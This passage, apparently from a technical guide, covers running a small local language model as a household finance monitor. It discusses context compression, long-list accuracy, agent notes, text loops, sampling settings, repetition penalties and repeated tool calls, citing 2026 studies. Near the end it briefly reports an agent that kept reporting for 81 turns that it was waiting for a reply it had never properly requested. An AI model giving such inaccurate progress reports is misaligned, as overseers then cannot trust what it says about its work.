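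History compression replaces the older parts of the conversation with a summary. LocalAI's *Context compression* describes one version, which is off by default. In its example settings, compression starts when the text reaches 75% of the window. The server keeps the most recent 8,000 tokens and replaces the oldest complete turns with a summary of up to 2,048 tokens. If the result is still too long, the server drops the oldest summary. The rent rule could therefore remain after one compression and be lost in a later one. An agent that loses the record of its earlier tool calls can also repeat them.

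Compressing a conversation can lose even instructions kept in a dedicated file. LM Studio's *Changelog* (2026) listed a fix in November 2026 for its agent program, Bionic, which had been losing the standing rules stored in AGENTS.md after compression. Compression also works poorly for financial records, because a short summary can't preserve 160 separate amounts. The description of *Context Compactor*, a plug-in that adds compression to LM Studio, recommends it for long working conversations but not for bulk data analysis.

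A model can also ignore a rule that is still in the window. The weaker local models that ignored UNU's chart rules gave far more weight to the latest user message than to the system prompt, and they followed the same instruction when a user typed it. A harness can therefore repeat a few short rules in the message that starts each run. Ollama protects that message only until the model makes its first tool call, when the tool result becomes the latest message.

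### How much of the window a model uses well

A larger window prevents truncation, but the model may still make more mistakes as the text gets longer. *Staying on Task* (Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg, 2026) measured this for work that resembles processing a ledger. The model had to do something simple to every record in a long list and write out all the results. The four kinds of task were adding and subtracting, sorting identifiers, looking up codes, and transforming tables.

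The NVIDIA researchers varied the difficulty, layout and length. For three of the tasks, the records came numbered in order, numbered but shuffled, or in order without numbers. Input and output together ranged from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Each model that could handle the full range of lengths processed 1,440 documents, with temperature set to zero and an instruction not to think.

The small models did much worse on longer documents. Falcon-H1 34B got 71.9% of records exactly right at 4,000 tokens and 3.6% at 128,000. Olmo 3.1 32B fell from 41.9% to 8.3% at 32,000 tokens, the longest it could handle. Qwen3.5 35B-A3B declined less and still got about 41% right at 128,000 tokens, but it completed only 2 of 240 documents at that length without an error. Falcon-H1 and the 30-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Nano completed none.

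Many errors came from models losing their place in the list. In the sorting task without record numbers, models often wrote a correctly sorted list of the wrong identifiers. Removing the numbers lowered accuracy at 128,000 tokens by 64% on sorting and 66% on lookups, averaged over all the models, including some too large for a home computer. Overall, shuffled records with numbers were easier than ordered records without them. In a household ledger, a model that lost its place could give a supermarket's category to the train ticket on the next line, then make the same mistake on every line after that.

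The longest documents required more than 60,000 tokens of output, far more than any nightly report. The shortest are closer to household use, with about 2,000 tokens of input, enough for about 50 transactions. Falcon-H1 got more than a quarter of the records wrong even on the shortest documents, but that average includes hard versions of the tasks, such as sums of 16 numbers. Reasoning might also have reduced the errors. The exact error rates may not apply to sorting payments into categories, but the effects of length and numbering are large enough to plan for. Willette and colleagues recommend giving every item a stable ID, saving the output in chunks, and splitting long jobs into small, simple tasks.

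### Notes kept between runs

A model doesn't learn from its previous runs. If the harness starts a new conversation each night, the model has only what the harness gives it, so anything worth keeping must be stored outside the conversation. A popular approach is to let the agent write notes to files and read them later.

*Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (Shutova, Olenina and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such notes can replace a ledger. In its accounting problems, several people pay for one another, and at the end the agent has to work out who owes whom. The researchers sent the messages one at a time, including some unrelated to money, and cleared the conversation after each, so the agent had to rely on its files.

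On the 15 longest problems, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 16% of the answers right. Gemini 3.8 Flash got 7%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 4% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 1%. Gemini 3.0 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5 got none right. None of these models is small, and DeepSeek's, which have open weights, are far too large for a home computer.

The main cause was faulty records rather than bad arithmetic. The agents most often left transactions out of their files, but they also recorded some twice and invented others. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, entered a €57 lunch twice and recorded that Alice had bought Bob a €15 sandwich, although no message mentioned one. In another file, two museum payments of €45 and €48 appeared as one.

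The agents processed the vast majority of messages correctly, but the scoring was strict because a single missing payment usually makes the final settlement wrong. A missing payment makes a household total wrong too. In a smaller test, Gemini 3 Pro solved 73% of problems with 10 transactions, 67% with 20 and 20% with 50. The example household reaches 50 transactions in nine or ten days. Instructions on how to organize the files helped Gemini 3.1 Pro, but DeepSeek V4 Flash still solved none of the long accounting problems. A 9-billion-parameter model seems unlikely to keep more accurate accounts.

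### Keeping the record outside the model

The household can avoid these bookkeeping errors by making the database the only record of transactions, budgets, bills and past alerts. The model's notes should contain only information that doesn't fit in the database, such as "the family is planning to move", and never an amount. If the household's search tool returns only 20 rows, it should also give the total number of matches. When Shutova and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro the 20 most relevant messages and no notes, it solved every problem with 10 transactions but none with 50.

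Each run should start with a fresh context, so that it doesn't depend on a message from twelve nights ago. Saved notes can still accumulate, and one 30-token sentence a night adds up to nearly 11,000 tokens in a year, more than the household's monthly transactions. The harness should therefore limit their length. A single run can also overflow if the model reasons at length or a search returns too much, so the harness should count the tokens before every model call, leave room for the answer, and send the user an error message if the text won't fit.

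Rules that matter should be in code. To enforce "never treat the rent as unusual", the harness can remove the rent from the list of payments that the model checks. The rule should specify both the landlord and the expected amount. If it specifies only the landlord, the household won't get a warning when the rent is charged twice or goes up by $300. Rules that are too vague for code, such as "don't bother me about presents in December", have to stay in the instructions, where the model may fail to follow them.

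Long lists should go to the model in batches. When the household first sets up its monitor, it might need to categorize 160 transactions from one month. The harness can split them into eight batches of 20, each in a fresh context with about 800 tokens of transactions. The model returns only each transaction's ledger ID and category, so it can't change the dates or amounts.

The harness then compares the IDs it sent with the IDs it got back, before anything reaches the ledger. If the model returns only 19 of the 20 transactions, the harness can send the missing one again. Comparing IDs also catches invented transactions, as well as an error that a line count would miss, where the model skips one transaction and repeats another but still returns 20 lines.

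Matching IDs don't prove that the categories are right. The model could return all 20 IDs in order and still put each category one line too low. Batching also makes it harder to compare transactions. If a streaming service charges the household twice and the payments fall in different batches, the two charges are never in the context window together, so the harness should check for duplicate charges with a database query.

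## When the model repeats the same text

In a text loop, the model repeats the same passage within one answer, usually until it reaches a token limit. This can happen even with a batch of 20 transactions. The user might open the nightly report and find "The water bill is due on 20 November" 300 times. If the loop starts in the reasoning, there may be no report at all, because the model used every token restating that the rent went out on the 1st. In the forum thread *Gemma4*, someone running Gemma 4 on a Mac with 32 GB of memory reports that it "almost always devolves into looping thoughts", whichever coding agent they use.

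Repetition is harder to notice when a list still has the expected number of entries. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked the smallest Gemma 4 model, E2B, for the 88 constellations. The model numbered its list to 88, but while the first 47 entries were mostly right, the other 41 were all "Volans". A household's model could likewise return all 20 ledger IDs but file every transaction after the twelfth under "groceries", and the harness's ID check would pass.

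A model can get stuck repeating the same text even when its figures are correct. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) describes a model further trained on financial examples. It repeated one sentence pattern up to the length limit on all 27 artificial test inputs, but it seldom did so on real ones. The figures in the repeated sentences mostly matched the input.

### How often models loop

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave reasoning models 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students. They collected 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures between 0 and 1, with up to 30,000 tokens per answer. An answer counted as looping if any sequence of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times. At temperature zero, looping was common:

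| Model | Parameters | Answers that looped |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 7 billion | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 32 billion | 37% |
| OpenThinker3 | 1.5 billion | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 | 7 billion | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 32 billion | 4% |

All of these models except QwQ-32B are distilled, meaning their developers trained them on text written by a larger model, called the teacher. QwQ-32B is OpenThinker3's teacher. A distilled model that had learned its teacher's behavior perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the looping to errors in learning.

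Harder problems produced more loops. OpenThinker3 1.5B looped in 51% of its answers to the hardest problems and 13% of its answers to the easiest. Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models were an exception, as they often found the answer and then got stuck repeating something like "We'll produce answer in plain text." A finance monitor with this fault could identify an unpaid water bill but never send the alert.

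All of these models date from the first half of 2025, but newer ones still loop. In Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (2026), Qwen3.5-4B looped in 22.9% of its answers to demanding reasoning prompts at temperature zero. Lazaridis and colleagues tested four Gemma 4 models with up to 31 billion parameters, mostly on prompts asking for long lists. At a temperature of 0.7, the models looped in 46 of 384 answers (12%). *One Byte, One Token* (2026) reports that Qwen3.8-27B repeated itself in 2 of 10 attempts at a long Chinese task, but in none of 3 attempts in another run. If the true rate is 20%, three attempts will show no loop about half the time, so a household can't rule out looping by trying a prompt a few times.

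These tasks are all longer or harder than sorting five transactions, so the household's model should loop less often. However, most of what a finance monitor writes is structured, which may make loops more likely. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) compared prose with structured output such as tables, lists and JSON, a text format that harnesses commonly use for tool calls. With the developers' recommended settings, Qwen3-4B looped in 21% of its structured answers and none of its prose answers, while Llama 3.1 8B looped in 16% of its structured answers and 7% of its prose answers.

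It isn't obvious that a larger model would help. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, found no significant link between size and looping on 700 tasks designed to provoke it. But their results for Qwen3 contain two opposite trends. Loops of repeated sentences fell from 10.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model to 4.3% for the 32-billion one, while loops of repeated digits, which come from long calculations such as square roots, rose from 18.9% to 26.4%. A household that leaves its sums to code avoids most of the digit loops, so it would probably still benefit from the larger model. (Two hosted models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, looped on about 5% of the tasks with reasoning on.)

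### Why a model goes back to the same step

Pipis and colleagues describe two ways in which errors in learning cause loops. One involves steps that are hard to learn. Suppose the model is trying to work out why the ledger and the bank disagree by $26.00. It could check five useful things next, such as a dropped duplicate or a refund with the wrong sign, and the right one depends on the details of the case. It could also reread the statement, which is always easy but never helps it find the cause.

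In the training examples, the teacher picks the right check 70% of the time and rereads 30% of the time. The small model can't tell from the details which of the five checks is right. Proposition 3.1 in the paper gives the probabilities it will learn. If p is the share of the easy step in the training data and n is the number of hard steps the model can't tell apart, then:

- the easy step gets p = 0.30
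- each hard step gets (1 − p) / n = 0.70 / 5 = 0.14

Training rewards a model for giving high probability to whatever comes next in the examples. A model that can't tell the situations apart gets the best average score by matching how often each action comes next across all the examples, which is 30% of the time for rereading and 14% for each of the five checks.

Rereading is now the most likely single step, so at temperature zero the model rereads, even though the teacher would usually have made progress. Rereading adds no new information, so the model makes the same choice again. This happens only when there are three or more indistinguishable checks. With two, each would have a probability of 0.35, and the model would run one of them instead of rereading.

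The proposition covers an extreme case, since real models can usually tell some of the options apart. But Pipis and colleagues found the same pattern in an answer from OpenThinker3 1.5B, which kept restating that the letters in each two-letter word were in alphabetical order. They cut the answer off just before the final loop and had the student and the teacher each continue it 50 times at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5 judged the continuations and found a useful new idea in 1 of the student's and 34 of the teacher's.

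The other cause is an error that recurs whenever a similar decision comes up. This can happen even when the model has learned the right options almost perfectly. If five checks are equally good, the model should give each a probability of 0.20, but it might give one of them 0.22. That check tends to stay slightly ahead each time the model returns to the decision, and at temperature zero the model always picks the most probable option. So it looks for a dropped duplicate, finds nothing, starts over and makes the same check again. In another AIME answer, OpenThinker3 1.5B reached a contradiction, restarted its analysis, and repeated essentially the same mistake five more times.

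To isolate this effect, the researchers trained a very small model to search a simple maze with five branches. It reached the goal about 99% of the time at higher temperatures, but only 44% of the time at temperature zero, because it kept going back down the same branches.

### What temperature can and can't fix

Temperature zero looks like the natural setting for bookkeeping, because the same payment should get the same category every night. However, it is also the setting at which a small preference for repeating becomes a certainty. Mathematically, a temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales them so that they add up to 1. Treating each step in the $26.00 example as a single token gives:

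| Temperature | Chance of rereading | Chance of rereading 20 times in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 30% | less than one in a billion |
| 0.5 | 48% | less than one in a million |
| 0.2 | 90% | 12% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

Every reasoning model that Pipis and colleagues tested looped less as the temperature rose. But a higher temperature doesn't teach the model which check is right. At a temperature of 1.0, it picks the right one only 14% of the time. If every wrong step leads back to the same decision, it needs about seven attempts on average, compared with 1.4 for the teacher. In a version of the maze with a hard-to-learn branch, the small model's answers at 1.0 were 2.7 times as long as those of a perfect learner. The smaller OpenThinker3 models also wrote longer answers than their teacher at high temperatures, even though they had largely stopped looping. Pipis and colleagues therefore call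 raising the temperature a stopgap.

Real loops are also more persistent than the table suggests, because each repetition makes the next one more likely. The researchers trained a model on data in which only one in every 1,000 examples was a pure loop. The model behaved almost normally at first, but once it had looped for a while, its probability of continuing to loop rose toward 1.

Another common setting, top-p, can then prevent the model from breaking out of the repetition. It keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach a certain share of the probability, such as 90%, and discards the rest. Chen and Wang show that when one token reaches 90% by itself, it is the only token left, so the model always picks it. They fed repeated sentences to eleven models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Depending on the model, it took between 5 and 71 repetitions before half of the sentences had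 only one possible token at every position.

Very random settings can prevent looping but make answers less complete, which makes them a poor choice for a ledger. When Chen and Wang ran Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 1.0 without top-p, none of its 360 structured answers looped to the limit, compared with 54 at the recommended settings. But the share of answers with at least 90% of the requested items fell from 53% to 23%.

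Developers generally advise against using temperature zero, also called greedy decoding, for reasoning. In *Seems to enter in a loop when thinking*, Stilgar complained that a local model kept proposing the same code, and a reply quoted Qwen's instructions: "DO NOT use greedy decoding". Temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical answers either. When QwQ-32B continued the same text five times at that setting, it produced two different results.

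The harness can also keep categories consistent by reusing the one the user has confirmed for a payee. For payments to other payees, the developer's recommended temperature is the safest starting point. Turning reasoning off may also help with short tasks. Pipis and colleagues found that several ordinary chat models barely looped, while reasoning models from the same family looped heavily. Turning reasoning off doesn't always prevent loops, though, and Gemma 4 E2B still looped in seven of eight attempts at the constellations without it.

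### Repetition penalties and figures that must recur

Most model servers also offer a repetition penalty, which lowers the score of tokens that have already appeared. This is risky for a finance monitor, because amounts, account numbers and punctuation have to recur. *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties* (Hollows, 2026) reports a test in which Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote JSON in 200 real-world formats. The results were valid 97% of the time without a penalty, 95.5% with a penalty of 1.1, which Hollows identifies as Ollama's default, and 23% with a penalty of 1.3.

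The collapse follows from how the penalty works. If a token has already appeared and its score is positive, the software divides that score by the penalty. This model's top score is typically about 24.8, so a penalty of 1.1 lowers it by 2.3 and a penalty of 1.3 lowers it by 5.7. Scores are on a logarithmic scale, so at temperature zero and a penalty of 1.1, a token that has already appeared loses to a new one unless the model rated it about 10 times as likely. At 1.3, it has to be about 300 times as likely, and quotation marks and brackets often aren't.

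A repetition penalty could also make the model copy an amount incorrectly. Suppose the model has to copy $412.00 from a database into an alert. If it treats "412" as a single token, the penalty lowers the score of "412" but not of "421", which hasn't appeared. Models that write one digit at a time should have less trouble, because most digits will have appeared already, and dividing positive scores by the same number doesn't change their order. Hollows counted invalid JSON, not wrong amounts, so it isn't clear how often this would happen. Lazaridis and colleagues saw the same effect on words. With a penalty of 1.3, Gemma 4 E4B wrote "I cannot help with thus" and invented programming commands to avoid repeating real ones. At 1.15, its code was unaffected.

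A presence penalty instead subtracts a fixed amount from the score of any token that has already appeared. Qwen recommends a presence penalty of 1.5 for general reasoning and none for precise coding, according to AlphaNeural's *Qwen3.5 9B*. Copying figures is closer to precise coding. A fixed penalty also does little once a loop has started. In ten of the eleven models Chen and Wang tested, a presence penalty of 1.0 left at least 77% of the repeated passages inescapable.

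DRY ("Don't Repeat Yourself") is more selective because it penalizes only tokens that would continue a sequence that has already appeared. In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026) report that DRY cut their measure of repetition by 47% across three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. On a 70-billion-parameter model, it didn't noticeably lower scores for math or general knowledge.

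Chen and Wang got worse results using DRY with small models. It lowered scores on two math benchmarks by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, because calculations often reuse the same expressions. When a prompt asked for word-for-word repetition, the success rate fell from above 90% to about 10%. DRY also stops looking for matches at newlines, colons and quotation marks, so it misses many loops in JSON. Chen and Wang's alternative counts how often a continuation has recurred. With it, only one of 1,800 structured answers looped until it reached the limit, and math accuracy didn't fall. But it also made copying less reliable, and it requires a modified version of the model server.

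If the harness inserts the amounts and account numbers, a repetition penalty can't change them. The household could then keep a mild penalty of 1.1, though it may not stop the repetition. In the forum thread *Qwen/Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (and FP8) has landed*, a user reports that the model still repeated itself with that penalty once the context reached about 30,000 tokens.

Retraining addresses the cause more directly. Liquid AI found the tokens where loops began and trained Qwen3.5-4B to prefer other tokens there. The model's looping rate fell from 22.9% to 1%, and its benchmark scores rose. These are the company's own measurements, but they suggest that a household should look for a model whose developer has trained it against looping. After retraining, low temperatures gave better scores than high ones, so a model like this might also be safe to run at a temperature near zero.

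### Stopping a loop that has started

A token limit is the simplest safeguard. Qwen3.8-27B wrote about 1,060 tokens a minute on Willison's laptop. At that speed, a loop that filled its entire context window of 262,144 tokens would last more than four hours. With a limit of 2,000 tokens per answer, the loop would end in two minutes. The harness should treat any answer that reaches the limit as a failure.

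A detector can stop the model sooner by checking the text as it arrives. Liquid AI's rule flags a passage that repeats at least four times and covers at least 60 characters. Lazaridis and colleagues compared a similar detector with human judgments of 81 answers. About 88% of the answers it flagged were loops, and it caught 82% of the loops.

A rule that is too loose would stop good answers. When Pipis and colleagues counted any 10 tokens that appeared 10 times as looping, QwQ-32B's looping rate rose from 4% to 49%, and nearly all the extra cases they inspected were harmless repetition. Ledgers also repeat harmlessly. If groceries make up 30% of the household's transactions, about one in ten batches of 20 will contain four grocery transactions in a row by chance, but fewer than one in a thousand will contain eight. The harness could therefore catch a collapsed list by ignoring the IDs and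 flagging any batch with eight identical categories in a row.

These detectors miss loops in which the wording changes. Duan and colleagues found that models often keep returning to the same idea before they start repeating the same words. The token limit still stops these loops, but later.

After stopping a loop, the harness should discard the text and start again from the original input. Pipis and colleagues had QwQ-32B take over one of OpenThinker3 1.5B's answers at two points. At the earlier point, QwQ-32B corrected the mistake and solved the problem in all five attempts. At the later point, after OpenThinker3 had already repeated itself several times, QwQ-32B got stuck in the same loop in all five. The retry also needs a temperature above zero, because otherwise the model will probably produce the same loop again. If the second attempt fails too, the harness should leave the categories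 blank and tell the user that the run failed. The harness also needs a separate check for repeated tool calls, since each answer in such a series can look normal on its own.

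## When the agent repeats the same tool call

On the night of 20 November, the monitor's model requests this month's statement and receives 107 transactions. It looks up the budget, then requests the same statement again. The harness can detect the repeat only by comparing each tool call with earlier ones.

### What counts as a looping action

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, define a looping action as a tool call that repeats an earlier call with the same arguments and gets the same result. Let aₜ be the call at step t and oₜ its result. A function κ puts each call into a standard form, so that spacing and the order of the arguments don't matter. Each step then has a signature:

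xₜ = (κ(aₜ), oₜ)

Step t is a looping action if xₜ = xᵢ for some earlier step i. A run with at least one looping action is a looping run, and the loop rate is the share of runs that loop. In the example household, the rule works like this:

| Step | Tool call | Result | Looping action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Statement, checking account, 1–20 November | 107 transactions | No |
| 2 | Budget for November | $450 for groceries | No |
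| 3 | Statement, checking account, 1–20 November | The same 107 transactions | Yes |
| 4 | Statement, 1–20 November, checking account | The same 107 transactions | Yes |
| 5 | Statement, checking account, 1–20 November | 108 transactions | No |

Step 4 counts as a repeated call because only the order of the arguments has changed, but step 5 doesn't because a new payment has arrived, which gives the model new information.

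The rule misses near-repeats, such as a request for 1–21 November that returns the same transactions. Chen and colleagues found that, with the full history available, near-repeats were more common in tasks the model solved than in tasks it failed. Exact repeats were more common in failed tasks, so they are the better warning sign.

### How often models loop

Chen and colleagues ran their main tests on CodeGym, which turns programming problems into tasks that a model solves through tool calls. In one task, the model counts clusters of online servers on a grid by searching for unvisited servers and marking each one as visited. In one run, the model made the same search three times without marking the server it had found, so the search kept returning that server.

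Each model attempted 300 such tasks at temperature zero, with up to 30 turns per task. In the compressed setting, the harness summarized older steps whenever the history passed 4,096 tokens.

| Model | Loop rate, full history | Loop rate, compressed history |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 29.0% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 26.0% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (hosted) | 21.3% | 34.3% |

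A larger model helps less than a household might hope. Qwen3 32B still looped in about a quarter of its runs with nothing missing from its history. (Gemini's harness compressed the history at 1,400 tokens, because its runs were shorter.)

Looping runs also failed more often, at 59.5% compared with 33.4% for other runs, averaged over six models with compressed histories. Four of the six were hosted Gemini models, but the small ones had the same pattern, with 85% against 68% for Qwen3 8B and 71% against 48% for Qwen3 14B. A hard task could cause both looping and failure, so this doesn't prove that loops cause failures. But a run has a limited number of steps, and Qwen3 8B's looping runs wasted an average of 6.5.

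The risk grows as a run gets longer. When Qwen3 8B had its full history, looping actions made up 2.3% of its first five steps, 6.8% of the next five and 13.9% of steps 16 to 20. With compression, the figures were 4.1%, 22.3% and 42.8%. At these rates, the household's ten-call run would have about one looping action every two nights with the full history, and more than one a night with compression. The nightly routine is simpler than a programming puzzle, so its rates should be lower, but the increase over a run is still a good reason to keep runs short.

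Repeated calls can also trigger context compression. A statement with 107 transactions takes up about 4,280 tokens, so two copies exceed an 8,192-token window. If the harness then summarizes the older steps, the summary may omit the first request, and the model may fetch the statement a third time.

### Why a record can prevent repeats or encourage them

Chen and colleagues tested how much the record matters at 300 points in Qwen3 8B's runs, all after compression. At each point, the model chose its next action eight times with its latest completed call in the history and eight times with that call deleted. It repeated the call 3.3% of the time with the record and 48.8% of the time without it.

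But a record doesn't always prevent repeated calls. In about a quarter of the compressed runs, the model repeated a call that was still in its context word for word. Summaries designed to list every past action didn't help much either, with loop rates between 52.0% and 62.7%. A record also becomes less effective as other steps accumulate. At points where the model had looped, it repeated the call 4.9% of the time if the record ended right after that call, but 16.5% of the time with the later steps included.

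Failed calls seem to have the opposite effect. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested whether an error message makes a small model less likely to repeat its mistake. The six models had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than the 4 to 35 billion NVIDIA recommends for a home agent.

Gumaan's measure is called corrective gain. C is the text the model has before the attempt, a is the call that fails, and o is the error message:

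G = log P(a | C) − log P(a | C, a, o)

The first term is the log-probability that the model writes the call before the attempt, and the second is the log-probability that it writes the same call again with the failure in its context. If the error message works as intended, the call becomes less likely and G is positive. G was negative on average for all six models. In a simulated office with twelve tools, it averaged −17.38, or about −1 per token, so each token of the failed call became nearly three times as likely.

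A failure record contains both the text of the call and the news that it failed. To separate their effects, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral one, n, which acknowledged the call without saying whether it had worked. The increase then splits into two parts:

- copying = log P(a | C, a, n) − log P(a | C)
- meaning = log P(a | C, a, o) − log P(a | C, a, n)

They add up to −G. Copying accounted for 14.5 of the 17.38, or 83%. The effect of meaning should have been strongly negative if the models had learned from the error, but it was slightly positive, possibly because the message mentioned the tool and the faulty argument again. In a second test, on repairing computer programs, the effect of meaning was slightly negative, so the models used some of the information in the error message, but copying had a much larger effect.

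Given a choice of four calls (the failed one, the correct one and two other wrong ones), the models assigned the failed call an average probability of 0.06 before the attempt and 0.54 after it. In the household's case, a very small model that searches a "merchant" column and gets an error could become more likely to search "merchant" again, even if the error message gives the correct column name, "payee".

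So models were less likely to repeat a call when the record showed that it had completed, but more likely to when it showed that the call had failed. The two experiments tested different kinds of calls. Chen and colleagues examined calls that the model was already inclined to make. At the points where Qwen3 8B had looped, it chose the call 73.7% of the time before the call had ever run, and 16.5% of the time once the call and its result were on record. It had less reason to make the call again because it already had the result. Gumaan altered correct calls to create mistakes that the models would seldom have made themselves. The record gave the models a wrong call to copy while the task was still unfinished.

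The two studies agree on cases where the model makes its own mistakes. Gumaan let Qwen2.5 0.5B choose its own calls on 24 tasks at temperature zero. When failed calls stayed in the history, 31% of the model's failures exactly repeated an earlier failed call, compared with 80% when failed calls were deleted. The model was already likely to make that call, and deleting the record gave it the same text that had led to the mistake.

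The harness can replace a failed call with a short description instead of keeping it word for word or deleting it. Chen and colleagues found that a one-line description of a completed call prevented repeats almost as well as the full record. Qwen3 8B repeated the call 17.6% of the time with the description, 15.3% with the full record and 43.3% with neither. For failed calls, Gumaan found that a description removed 76% of the increase in log-probability. The household's harness can therefore keep successful calls with their results, and replace a failed one with "Attempt 1 failed: the ledger search used a column that doesn't exist."

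This may matter less for the models a household would use. Within each family Gumaan tested, the larger model was less affected. A line fitted to all six models reaches zero effect at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves that point to between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan warns against relying on it. UNU's data-analysis agent did correct its column names after the harness returned each error.

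### Blocking, reminding and retraining

Chen and colleagues also compared ways to stop looping actions in Qwen3 8B with a compressed history:

| Remedy | Runs with a looping action | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% |
| Reminder when the model is stuck | 58.7% | 23.7% |
| Self-critique when the model is stuck | 55.3% | 24.3% |
| Ending the run when the model is stuck | 57.3% | 21.7% |
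| Temperature of 0.7 | 63.3% | 29.3% |
| Repetition penalty of 1.2 | 65.7% | 29.0% |
| Duplicate blocker | 5.7% | 25.3% |
| Training on its own loops (DeLoop) | 6.1% | 25.9% |
| DeLoop and duplicate blocker | 1.3% | 27.7% |

The duplicate blocker is the best option a household can add to its own harness. It blocks a repeated call and returns the earlier result with a warning. The model still issued a repeated call in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as without the blocker, so the blocker didn't save tokens or time. It mainly prevents the repeated call from having any effect, which is essential for a payment but of little use for a database query.

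A blocker can also refuse useful calls, since about 30% of Qwen3 8B's repeated calls returned something new. In the household's run, the grocery total changes after the model files a supermarket payment, so a second request for it is reasonable. The harness should clear its list of past queries after every change to the ledger. It could also run every query, since reading a local database takes almost no time, and step in only when the result hasn't changed.

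Surprisingly, the loop rate rose at the higher temperature, even though raising the temperature reduces text loops. This may be partly because the longer runs gave the model more chances to repeat itself. The share of solved tasks also rose, but a difference of four points on 300 tasks could be chance. A household that raises the temperature to prevent text loops still needs a check for repeated calls.

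DeLoop changes the model itself. Chen and colleagues searched Qwen3 8B's own runs for looping actions and paired each with the first later action in the same run that was different and didn't loop. They then trained the model on 8,000 pairs to prefer the action that didn't loop, without labels from people or other models. The average task took 4.67 steps after training, down from 15.

At points where the original model had looped, the trained one submitted a final answer 24.0% of the time, up from 3.6%. Stopping sooner did not lower the success rate on the 164 tasks that the trained model answered especially quickly. Chen and colleagues found that both versions solved 30.1% of them, the trained one in 2.7 steps and the original in 13. In the larger models, training also raised the share of tasks solved, from 45.1% to 52.3% for Qwen3 14B and from 37.7% to 44.8% for Qwen3 32B.

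The benefit of training varies with the task. In ScienceWorld, a simulated science lab, a version of Qwen3 8B trained on a wider mix of loops still looped in 83.5% of runs, down from 96.5%. A household couldn't collect the training data itself, because at one looping action every two nights, collecting 8,000 training pairs would take more than 40 years.

### Changing what the model sees after an error

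Gumaan's test with Qwen2.5 0.5B compared several ways for a harness to handle a failed call:

| Treatment of failed calls | Failures that repeat an earlier one | Runs that end in a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and its error | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| Add "do not repeat" to the instructions | 24% | 17% | 58% |
| Replace the call with a description | 16% | 8% | 33% |
| Delete the call (clean restart) | 80% | 67% | 33% |
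| Keep the call but prevent the model from writing it again | 8% | 12% | 42% |
| Use a description and prevent rewriting | 7% | 4% | 33% |

The test covered only 24 tasks and one very small model, so the ranking is more useful than the percentages. The clean restart was clearly the worst, but it might do better at a temperature above zero. If the household's harness restarts a run, it should add a short note about what went wrong so that the second attempt doesn't start from the same text.

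The model solved 14 of the 24 tasks with the "do not repeat" instruction and 10 without it. Repeated failures also fell, but that could be chance, and in Gumaan's direct measurements the instruction had no clear effect on the probability of repeating a call. Gumaan doesn't claim to know why the model solved more tasks. The instruction is easy to add, so a household may as well include it, but not as its only protection.

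Neither shortening the error message to a category name nor adding a hint about the correct argument made a measurable difference. Quoting the failed call in the message, as many programs do, roughly doubled the probability that the model would repeat it. Each additional recorded failure also made a repeat more likely, so the harness should step in after the first or second failure.

Preventing the model from repeating a call requires control over how the model server picks tokens, and it doesn't correct the mistake in the call. In one run, Qwen2.5 0.5B kept the faulty call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument, so each call was different but none worked.

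The treatments that reduced repetition the most did not increase the number of tasks solved. About 18% of the model's actions were sentences rather than tool calls, such as a statement that it had cancelled a meeting. A harness can stop such a model from wasting steps, but it can't give the model the ability to complete the tasks.

### Planning ahead and limiting the number of steps

Another way to avoid loops is to ask the model to plan all its calls in advance. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that choose one call at a time with agents that write a complete plan and revise it only when a call fails. On GrailQA, a set of questions that require several queries to a knowledge base, Gemini 3 Flash repeated a call in 29.3% of tasks when it chose one call at a time and in 1.9% when it planned ahead. Planning ahead also raised its accuracy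 from 69.1% to 84.5%.

Planning ahead helped other models much less. Qwen3 235B repeated calls in 2.2% of tasks when it worked step by step and 2.6% when it planned ahead. Planning therefore seems to help mainly models that often repeat calls. None of the four models was small enough to run on a home computer, and a small model might write worse plans.

The household can get much of the benefit without having its model plan. Five of the ten nightly calls are the same every time: tonight's transactions, the month's totals, the budget, the expected bills and the recent alerts. The harness can fetch this data in a fixed order and add it to the model's input. The model then makes only the other five calls, so those are the only ones it can repeat.

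A step limit stops any loop that these measures miss. It also stops an agent that is making no progress but isn't repeating exactly the same call. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent in a simulated software company that sent a question to the wrong colleague, then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply.

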